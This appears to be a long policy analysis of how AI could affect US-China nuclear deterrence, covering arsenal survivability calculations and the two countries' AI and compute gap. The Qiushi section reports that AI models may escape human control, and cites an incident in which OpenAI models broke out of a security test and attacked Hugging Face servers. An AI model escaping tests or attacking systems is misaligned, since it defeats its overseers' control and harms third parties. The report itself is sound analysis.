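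Chinese military researchers also warn against relying too much on AI. Two PLA institutes argued in a 2026 study that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. Other Chinese writers point out that AI for nuclear early warning has very little good data to learn from. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers must use tests, exercises and simulations. An enemy could also feed the system misleading data or circulate a fake video of a leader giving orders.

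The PLA is trying to acquire AI despite these warnings. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of its published requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024, including requests for AI to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. An army can want AI to help its officers and still worry that they will trust it too much. Jingdong Yuan (2026) adds that armed forces with more advanced AI have clear advantages over others, increasingly in the nuclear domain, so holding back would put either country at a disadvantage.

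### How far military writing reflects leaders' views

In ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the political scientist Fiona Cunningham explains why the PLA publishes so much. It has to teach its officers, and at least until about ten years ago some Chinese bookshops sold books that revealed what it was teaching them. It also has to disclose something about its nuclear forces, because a secret threat cannot deter anyone. But Cunningham says outside researchers cannot use these sources to learn China's war plans or what its leaders were thinking when they made a decision.

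Authors may also have their own reasons to stress a threat. A researcher who describes American AI as dangerous makes a case for funding Chinese AI, and a government that wants to deter the United States may be happy for foreigners to read that it is alarmed. China Brief acknowledges that analysis based on such writing is of limited use for predicting what China will do.

As Zhao's history illustrates, Chinese experts wrote for decades about their worries over American missile defences, but their readers could not have predicted when the leaders would order a large build-up. Published studies are therefore better evidence of the options Chinese planners are considering than of what Xi has decided. Silos, missile tests and purchases are stronger evidence of decisions, although they do not reveal the reasons. In July 2026, Xi led a meeting on military uses of AI, so the subject has at least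 reached the top of the government.

### The Qiushi essay

The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has more political authority than a military research journal. Its issue of 16 November 2026 included an essay on governing AI internationally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, in which Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. The journal repeated the warning word for word in a shorter web article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

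Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the term translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

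Qing warns that AI is shortening the time militaries take to make decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could make a conflict escalate quickly, but does not mention nuclear weapons. The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that is mostly about other problems, such as deepfakes, unequal access to AI and American export controls. Among other remedies, the essay proposes keeping AI under human control and leaving room for industry to experiment, but it does not call for slower development. Qing also suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief.

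The idea was not entirely new to Chinese official writing. Four months earlier, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, discussed an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a security test and attacked the servers of the company Hugging Face. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach to AI and rejected the idea of halting development. Zhong relied mostly on foreign experts for the claim that AI might escape control, and included one who thinks the fear is exaggerated. The November essay states the danger directly and quotes no doubters. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that senior Chinese officials had also called for preventing "risks beyond human control". The institute campaigns against building superintelligence and has a reason to look for encouraging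 signs.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Aschenbrenner expected China's government to make an all-out effort to build superintelligence once it understood the stakes. Ding thinks American officials are wrong to see the competition as a sprint to AGI. They disagree partly about who would be racing, because Chinese companies can pursue AGI without the government treating it as decisive.

Some Chinese companies are clearly pursuing AI that improves itself. According to the LessWrong post, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". According to the post, Chinese companies seem to take AGI seriously now, but not yet superintelligence. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue published in the People's Daily in January 2026, also treats AGI and superintelligence separately, and observes that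 people discuss AGI with enthusiasm.

Other Chinese writing describes AI mainly as a way to raise productivity. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, calls AI primarily a human-made tool, but also describes fierce competition between countries and says that China is closing the gap with the United States. Zhou is proud that leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the files anyone needs to run a model. A government that expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world would have a strong reason to forbid this. That reason is weaker while Chinese models are behind American ones, because publishing them gives away little that American companies lack.

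China's leaders could be deeply worried about American AI without believing in superintelligence. The fears in the New York Times review concern better sensors, faster decisions and more accurate weapons, which could come from AI well short of AGI. A government with those fears would build silos, improve its early warning and use AI in its armed forces, much as China is doing. China could also have a secret project to build AGI that doesn't appear in any published essay, but it would need very large computing centres, which are hard to hide.

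## Could AI find, disable or block a nuclear arsenal?

Chinese researchers fear that American AI could expose their missiles, and Pimpale thinks a large enough lead in AI would make a disarming strike affordable. Whether they are right depends on how well sensors work, how many weapons an attacker can spare, and what the defender does to hide its own. Published studies suggest that an attacker can already destroy most silos if it strikes before the missiles are launched. Missile trucks are getting easier to find but are still hard to hit, and submarines in the open ocean are very hard to find. Governments keep the best data secret, so these studies rely on physics, declassified history and the performance of commercial equipment.

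### Silos

A silo can't move, so once an attacker has located it, only its concrete protects it. Analysts estimate the chance that a warhead destroys it with a standard formula:

chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((R/M)²)

R is the greatest distance at which the warhead would still destroy the silo. M is the missile's median miss distance, so half of all shots land within M of the target. If M equals R, the chance of destroying the silo is 50%. If engineers halve M, the chance rises to 94%. The formula leaves out missiles that break down on the way.

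Missiles have become accurate enough that *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is undermining states' ability to protect their arsenals. Lieber and Press's summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center), estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press) estimates that two warheads from land-based Minuteman III missiles had a 79% chance in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now. The table applies the submarine figures to China's roughly 320 new silos, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

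| Warheads aimed at each silo | Total warheads | Silos left at 1985 accuracy | Silos left at 2017 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 291 | 32 |
| 2 | 640 | 265 | 3 |
| 3 | 960 | 241 | 0.3 (on average) |

Planners used to aim at most two warheads at a silo, because the first explosions could destroy the warheads that followed. Press says that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. But 960 warheads is nearly all the United States has on submarines, and Pimpale notes that only eight or nine of those submarines are normally at sea. Land-based missiles would have to supply the rest.

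Accuracy also affects how many civilians would die. The distance at which a warhead destroys a silo grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a missile that misses by half as much needs only an eighth of the power. The typical miss distance of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, so they need only about a sixty-fourth of the power. Their warheads can also explode in the air instead of on the ground, where the blast would throw up radioactive soil. An older American estimate in the Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* was that fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2 million and 20 million people. Press expects little or no fallout from accurate airbursts, though blast and heat would still kill people nearby.

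AI had little to do with these gains, which came mostly from better gyroscopes, accelerometers and fuzes. Launch on warning is the main protection silos have left, but it gives their owner very little time, because missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive within ten minutes.

### Listening for submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, but low-pitched sound can travel hundreds of kilometres. Navies therefore find submarines mostly by listening for their machinery and propellers (passive sonar). Modern submarines are so quiet that this works only at short range. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

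*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better software can only partly make up for this. A detector sensitive enough to pick up quiet submarines also raises too many false alarms. Suppose a network checks a million sounds an hour and mistakes one in 10,000 for a submarine. It would raise 2,400 false alarms a day while looking for a handful of submarines. If AI made these errors a hundred times rarer, there would be 24 a day, which a navy might be able to check. But if AI did this by ignoring faint sounds, it would also miss the quietest submarines.

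Submarines also move, so one can enter water that searchers have already covered. If it moves at random, the chance of having found it is roughly 1 − e^(−s), where s is the area searched so far divided by the region's area. Searching an area equal to the whole region gives a 63% chance. Searching three times that area gives 95%, and searching about seven times that area gives 99.9%.

The United States overcame these difficulties for part of the Cold War. In the 1960s and 1970s Soviet missiles had a short range, so many of the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. The US Navy put underwater microphones there and sent aircraft and attack submarines to track the submarines they detected. When longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in defended waters near home, called bastions, American submarines followed them there,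 and American spies tapped Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

According to Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often didn't know how exposed its fleet was. Winter-Levy agrees that American tracking was better than most people realise, but told 80,000 Hours that it never made a disarming strike possible. The Cold War therefore shows that missile submarines can become vulnerable without their owner noticing. But Soviet submarines were easier to find than American ones because they were noisy and had to use narrow passages, while American submarines had neither problem. According to Cote (2019), how hard submarines are to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them, and where.

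The United States probably can't do this as well today. Russian submarines have become much quieter, and a retired naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines when a crisis began. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to follow them, with 50 in 2022 compared to 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

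Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. China and Russia keep theirs close to home, where they can protect them with aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. New sensors are easier to install and maintain there than in a distant enemy's waters, so Stefanick expects them to help the defender sooner. American submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. However, Stefanick assumes that both sides' sensors and software will improve at about the same pace, which would be false if one side had a large lead in AI.

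### Radar, lasers and underwater drones

Radar satellites cannot detect a submerged submarine directly, but they might detect the waves it makes. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A satellite could detect these only by focusing on a small patch of sea, so its operators would already have to know roughly where the submarine was. A submarine 100 metres down and moving at five knots, about nine kilometres an hour, makes no detectable waves. Missile submarines can stay slow and deep for months, and better AI cannot recover a signal that isn't in the radar image.

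Lasers have a similar problem with depth. Suppose each metre of seawater removes 5% of the light. After a pulse travels 100 metres down and back, about one part in 28,000 remains. For a submarine at 200 metres, about one part in 800 million remains. Clouds also block lasers. Pimpale still considers radar and lasers in space the most important sensors to develop, because they could search the whole ocean without needing a starting location.

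Underwater drones can get much closer. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of them to find and follow missile submarines. But drones are still far from being able to send data from deep water in real time, so they would have to surface or visit an underwater station to report. Most also have limited endurance.

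The number of sensors a navy would need depends mainly on how far away each can detect a submarine. The table compares the South China Sea, where China is believed to keep missile submarines, with a 30-million-square-kilometre part of the open ocean. Its figures do not account for gaps or overlaps between sensors.

| Detection range | Sensors for the South China Sea (3.5 million km²) | Sensors for 30 million km² of ocean |
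|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 280,000 | 2.4 million |
| 10 km | 11,000 | 95,000 |
| 160 km | 44 | 370 |

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says that ships and uncrewed boats can now tow active sonars with a range of 100 miles (160 kilometres) or more. Active sonars send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes. If they worked that well against every submarine, a few hundred could cover a large part of an ocean. But a submarine can hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect it, so it can turn away, and a coating on its hull can absorb the sound. Enemy ships could also attack the boats, most easily in a bastion.

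Decoys would make the search even harder. A cheap drone could play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Clark and Walton recommend that the US Navy use drones carrying decoys and jammers near enemy sonars to protect its own attack submarines. Missile submarines could use such drones too.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Eli Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI as ways to find missile submarines. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real improvement, and a gradual one. Sanchez thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to these submarines will appear in the coming decades. Pimpale, by contrast, thinks that if AI greatly sped up the design and deployment of sensors, it could become practical to locate nearly all missile submarines within two to four years. Building a new class of submarine would take longer,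 five to seven years, even with very advanced AI.

These forecasts differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about AI. Sanchez and Stefanick consider technologies that engineers can already describe, while Pimpale considers what AI might add to them. Press also criticises the sceptics for testing each sensor alone, when navies combine many sensors with years of watching an enemy's habits. The United States tracked Soviet submarines this way. But combining sensors helps only if they pick up some trace of the submarine, and most sensors other than sonar detect little from a slow, deep one.

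### Finding and hitting missile trucks

Satellites can photograph trucks on open roads, and they pass over increasingly often. In the late 1980s, two French satellites could photograph a place once a day, showing details as small as 10 metres. The American company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites pass over about six times a day and show details as small as half a metre. Planet intends to increase this to as many as 30 passes a day. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could go 160 kilometres between passes four hours apart, but only 32 kilometres between passes 48 minutes apart.

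Cameras also need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and Fetter and Sankaran say that land areas have both only about 30% of the time. To keep watching at night and through cloud, a state needs radar. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that observing any given area 75% of the time at one-metre resolution would take 88 radar satellites, at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each.

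Each small satellite costs at most a hundredth as much as earlier ones, but it can survey only about a hundredth of the area. Covering the same area would take about a hundred of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, at least half as much as before. Mass production, or the lower engineering costs that Pimpale expects from AI, could reduce this further. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

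The attacker must then tell missile trucks from other vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would look just like a common lorry from outside. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among 300,000 lorries, and AI recognises 99% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers. It will flag 99 launchers and about 3,000 lorries. If it mistakes only one lorry in 10,000, it will flag about 30 lorries along with the 99 launchers, few enough for an attacker to follow or strike them all. AI could be very useful for reducing these errors because it can compare thousands of images and look for patterns, such as lorries that always travel with guards. The owner can disguise the guards too, or keep the launchers in tunnels and bring them out under cloud.

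An attacker that has found every missile truck must still hit them. A long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the truck may move in that time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the attacker would need up to a dozen warheads for a truck confined to one road, and at least several dozen for a truck that can use several roads or drive across country. Attacking 100 trucks would take 1,200 warheads at a dozen each, or 3,600 at three dozen each, which is about twice as many as the United States has deployed.

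The attacker could avoid using most of these warheads by sending new target coordinates to missiles in flight. The United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might use the communication link to interfere with them. Until that changes, better tracking will help mainly by narrowing the area an attacker has to bombard. Better tracking matters less in a surprise peacetime attack, when most trucks are in their garrisons.

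### Deception, and whether computers can see through it

The US Air Force once trained an AI system to recognise a single missile from a slanting angle. In a test made public in 2021, the system was shown several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Image recognition has improved enormously since that test, but a fault like this would still be dangerous, because an attacker relying on the system would greatly overestimate its strike's chance of success.

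An enemy can also cause such errors deliberately. Small changes to an image can make a recognition system misclassify it, and changes that fool one system often fool others built separately, so the enemy may not need access to the attacker's AI. Fetter and Sankaran add that a state can keep its best decoys hidden until war, which leaves the attacker nothing realistic to train its AI on. Press replies that AI is best at finding subtle patterns in noise and will improve with more data. This is a good reply about habits the enemy shows every day, but it is weaker about tricks saved for a war.

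Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that combining data from many sensors to find weapons can be computationally intractable when the enemy is using deception, meaning that the work grows so fast that no computer could finish it. Suppose satellites photograph 100 trucks and photograph them again an hour later. To follow the trucks, a computer must match each truck in the new images to one in the old images, and there are about 10^158 ways to do this. For two sets of images, a well-known method finds the best match in around a million steps. For three or more, nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and decoys and missed sightings add many more possibilities.

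But intractability describes how quickly the hardest cases get harder as the number of objects increases, and a real arsenal has a limited number of trucks. A truck that can drive 40 kilometres in an hour cannot have crossed China in that time, so a computer can ignore most of the 10^158 matches as impossible. It also needs only an answer good enough to aim with, not the best one. Intractability alone therefore probably wouldn't protect 100 widely scattered trucks, though it might matter if thousands of trucks and decoys kept crossing paths in tunnels.

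An arsenal is better protected when the attacker lacks information that computation can't supply. If a truck and a perfect decoy enter a tunnel together, no computer can tell from outside which one leaves. The attacker can still strike both if it has enough warheads. At a dozen warheads per target, striking 100 trucks and 900 perfect decoys would take 12,000 warheads. Striking five trucks and 45 decoys would take 600, which the United States has. Deception therefore protects a large arsenal much better than a small one, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

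AI can also help a state hide its weapons. It can generate fake radio traffic, choose unpredictable routes, and search satellite images of the state's own trucks for patterns an enemy might notice. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. The hiding state knows where its weapons are and needs only some of them to survive, but it doesn't know what its enemy can see. According to Press, even sceptics about AI accept that states will become less confident that their weapons are safe.

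### Disabling command and control

An attacker could try to block the order to retaliate instead of trying to find the weapons. AI is already good at finding software flaws, and the old software in nuclear command networks almost certainly has some. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* points out that more accurate weapons and better sensors also threaten the command posts.

However, these networks have many parts. The American one has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. An attacker who rehearses on the real network risks discovery, which the defender might treat as the start of a war. The defender can test its own systems freely and use AI to find flaws before an attacker does.

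Some states can retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia has a system called Perimeter that, in Pimpale's account, lets officers in a bunker order a launch if they can no longer reach the leadership. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. But a short delay could be very valuable to an attacker whose missiles were already on their way to the silos.

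### Blocking the missiles that survive

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors to defend against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. If five single-warhead missiles survive a first strike and eight interceptors target each warhead, the chance of stopping all five is about 99%, assuming each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. If the missiles also release 39 decoys that the defence can't tell from warheads, there are 44 objects and only one interceptor for each, so the chance of stopping all five warheads falls to about 5%.

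Missile defence therefore depends heavily on recognising decoys. AI could do this by comparing radar and heat readings from many sensors, but it would have to learn from an enemy's missile tests, which the enemy could disguise. Russia and China are also developing hypersonic gliders, which fly at altitudes of about 40 to 50 kilometres. The American interceptors that meet warheads in space can't attack anything below about 100 kilometres.

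The defence could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn. Interceptors on the ground or at sea can't get close enough to missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit. Suppose each one flies at four kilometres per second and has two minutes left after satellites detect the launch and someone decides to fire. It could then cover a circle with a radius of 480 kilometres, about one seven-hundredth of the Earth's surface.

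Interceptors in low orbit can't stay over one place, so if they are evenly spread, a state needs about 700 to keep one within reach of a launch. If the missile's engines burn for one minute less, the interceptor's range halves and the number needed quadruples to 2,800. Orbits that avoid the poles can reduce these numbers, and backups for interceptors that miss increase them. Stopping several missiles fired at once from the same place would take several times as many interceptors, and Pimpale proposes a constellation of about 100,000.

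Golden Dome would need to be far larger than the present system to stop a Russian or Chinese attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. That is about $175 billion a year, around a fifth of the American defence budget.

Press is more optimistic about stopping the few missiles left after a successful first strike. A new naval radar is about 35 times as sensitive as the older one, so a few ships could defend a much larger area. The improvement came from a better semiconductor material, not AI, although AI might help discover more such materials.

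### The chance of getting every target

Suppose a state hides 100 missile trucks and six submarines, the number of missile submarines China has in service. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each target, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 106 is 0.99 to the power of 106, or about 34%. If the chance for each target is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90%. If it is 95%, the chance of destroying them all falls below 1%, and about five targets survive on average. One of those might be a submarine, and General Anthony Cotton told the Senate that each of China's missile submarines carries up to 12 missiles.

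Whether one target survives is not really independent of whether the others do, and this can make complete success more or less likely. Suppose the attacker's tracking system works well nine times in ten, and the attacker then destroys each target with a probability of 0.999. One time in ten, decoys fool the system and that probability drops to 0.9. The average is still about 0.99, but the chance of destroying everything is about 81%, compared with about a third if the outcomes were independent. The danger for the attacker is that about 11 targets survive when decoys fool the system.

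In other cases the simple calculation is too optimistic. An attacker whose chance of destroying each weapon is 0.999 in peacetime exercises will expect a 90% chance of complete success. If there is a one in three chance that the enemy has a wartime trick that would save at least one weapon, the true chance is about 60%. The first explosions may also warn other crews, who then scatter.

The next table gives the largest number of hidden targets an attacker could face and still have a given chance of destroying them all, again assuming independence.

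| Chance of destroying each target | 50% chance of getting all | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | none |
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 | none |
| 0.99 | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 | 10 |

A state with ten hidden targets is thus at serious risk from an attacker that is 99% reliable, while a state with a hundred is much safer. The risk depends on how many are hidden when the attack comes. China might have only a few submarines hidden on a quiet day, but far more weapons hidden within days of a crisis beginning. The attacker would also have to destroy the silos and garrisons.

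### Evidence that would settle the question

A navy could test how well its submarines stay hidden by having one team hide them for several months, using decoys and jammers, while another team searches without being told where they are. If the searchers kept finding every submarine, Stefanick and Sanchez would be wrong. The navy would keep the result secret, but it might start protecting its submarines differently. American missile submarines now patrol mostly without escorts. If the United States started sending ships to guard them, it would probably no longer be confident that they could stay hidden in the ocean.

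Preparations to attack missile trucks would be easier to see, because they would probably include hundreds of new radar satellites and tests of nuclear missiles that could change course after launch. The most useful test of a missile defence would be against a large salvo with decoys its designers had never seen, since success against one missile with familiar decoys would show little.

The behaviour of the state hiding its weapons is less reliable evidence. If China moved missiles from submarines to silos, that might mean it had discovered that the United States could track the submarines. But if China kept sending the submarines out, that would not show they were safe, because the Soviet navy kept sending out submarines while the Americans were following them.

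## How China and the United States compare in AI, industry and military use

The effect that a lead in AI could have on a rival's nuclear forces depends on the size of the lead and on whether the leading state can build what its AI designs. As of late 2026, the United States has better AI models than China and several times as much computing power. China has the larger manufacturing industry and produces more ships, drones and electricity. It is hard to say which country gets more military use out of AI, because both keep much of that use secret.

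### The gap between the best models

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months, by the age of the American model that the best Chinese model can match. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

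Estimates from 2026 are close to that average but differ on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute put the same model and another Chinese one four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

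The choice of tests can explain some of this disagreement. The American agency found DeepSeek's model nearly level with the best American ones in mathematics, but much further behind in software, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. Skill in cybersecurity matters more than skill in mathematics for attacking a nuclear command network.

China's ranking also depends on the date, and is highest just after a Chinese release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, the best American model scored 65 on the index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could reach nine months, but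 notes that Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests, which lowered Chinese scores.

Percentages are much less useful. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. This is based on scores from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. A 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap means little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would cut it to 1.6% without changing any model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) called a gap of around 3% the lowest on record, yet DeepSeek's R1 had been only five points behind on Arena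 in February 2025.

### Whether the gap is widening

All these estimates compare released models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased models. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

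METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, though it is very unsure of that number. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

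Faster progress at Anthropic widens the gap with China only if Chinese companies speed up by less. The usual way of measuring the gap, in months, can hide this. Suppose a Chinese company starts seven months behind an American one, and the American company then doubles its pace. The table shows how far each company has got a year later, with one unit of progress equal to what either used to achieve in a month.

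| Chinese company's pace | Gap in units of progress | Months since the American company was at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 13 | 6.5 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 3.5 |

In the middle row, the gap in months has shrunk slightly while the gap in progress has almost doubled. The British finding that Chinese models are fewer months behind could therefore mean that China is catching up, or only that everyone is progressing faster.

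Chinese developers say their own models are accelerating their research too. They can also gain from American progress through distillation, which means training on American models' answers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that the United States had about 16 times China's computing power for training AI but a lead of only about 6.5 months, the Russian news site ServerNews reported. Without distillation, the institute estimates, the lead would be about 13 months, according to Heffernan. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) agrees that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The Chinese government rejects the accusation.

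Distillation is getting harder because American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and have strengthened their defences. The American government has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, argues that stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Pimpale thinks a leader would need two to five years to build a first-strike capability, so even a 24-month lead would only match the low end of that range.

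### Computing power

The American advantage is clearer in computing power than in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share was 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures cited in Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter.

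Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what analysts count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at 15%, but it counted only large clusters of chips and assigned them to countries by location, regardless of who uses them.

Estimates of China's total computing power are even less certain. The Institute for Progress put it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic) in October 2026, about a million of which Chinese companies rent in other countries. It expects 8.8 million by 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents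 by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power China had. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the systems.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the site could use, and from that estimated the number of chips. They checked the power estimate against the site's electrical substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

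The 7% figure compares two sites and does not measure the gap between the countries. Horinger is not China's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger one in Inner Mongolia with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 11% of Colossus 2, which should triple in size by late 2027.

### Why China has power but not chips

Horinger also shows that chips limit China more than electricity does. If Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, then Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. To match that with the chips used at Horinger, China would need about 2.4 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, which it could easily supply. But it would also need more chips than Huawei will make in all of 2026. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for that year at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make about 23 million.

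Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that to only about 11%. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

American policy could change this much faster than Huawei can. Since January 2026 the United States has considered applications to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

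China is well ahead of the United States in electricity. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* says that China generates about twice as much, but that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that spare power cannot make up for missing chips. American companies are short of power rather than chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028, and says that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. That ratio overstates China's lead, because much of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night.

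### Factories, robots and ships

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added by manufacturers, 2024 | about $4.7 trillion | about $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | about 295,000 | about 34,000 | 9 |
| Shipyard capacity, 2023 | about 23.2 million gross tons | under 100,000 gross tons | 232 |

All three figures favour China, but they differ greatly in how well they indicate military strength. Value added, which is the value of what factories produce minus the cost of their materials and parts, is the broadest and most reliable measure. Prices are lower in China, though, so China's lead in physical goods is larger than 1.6 to 1.

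The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. China also has about eight times as many manufacturing workers as the United States, so the two countries are adding robots at about the same rate per worker. But in a long war or an industrial explosion, the total number of robots matters more than the rate per worker. China has more than two million industrial robots at work, and Chinese companies now supply over half of those it installs.

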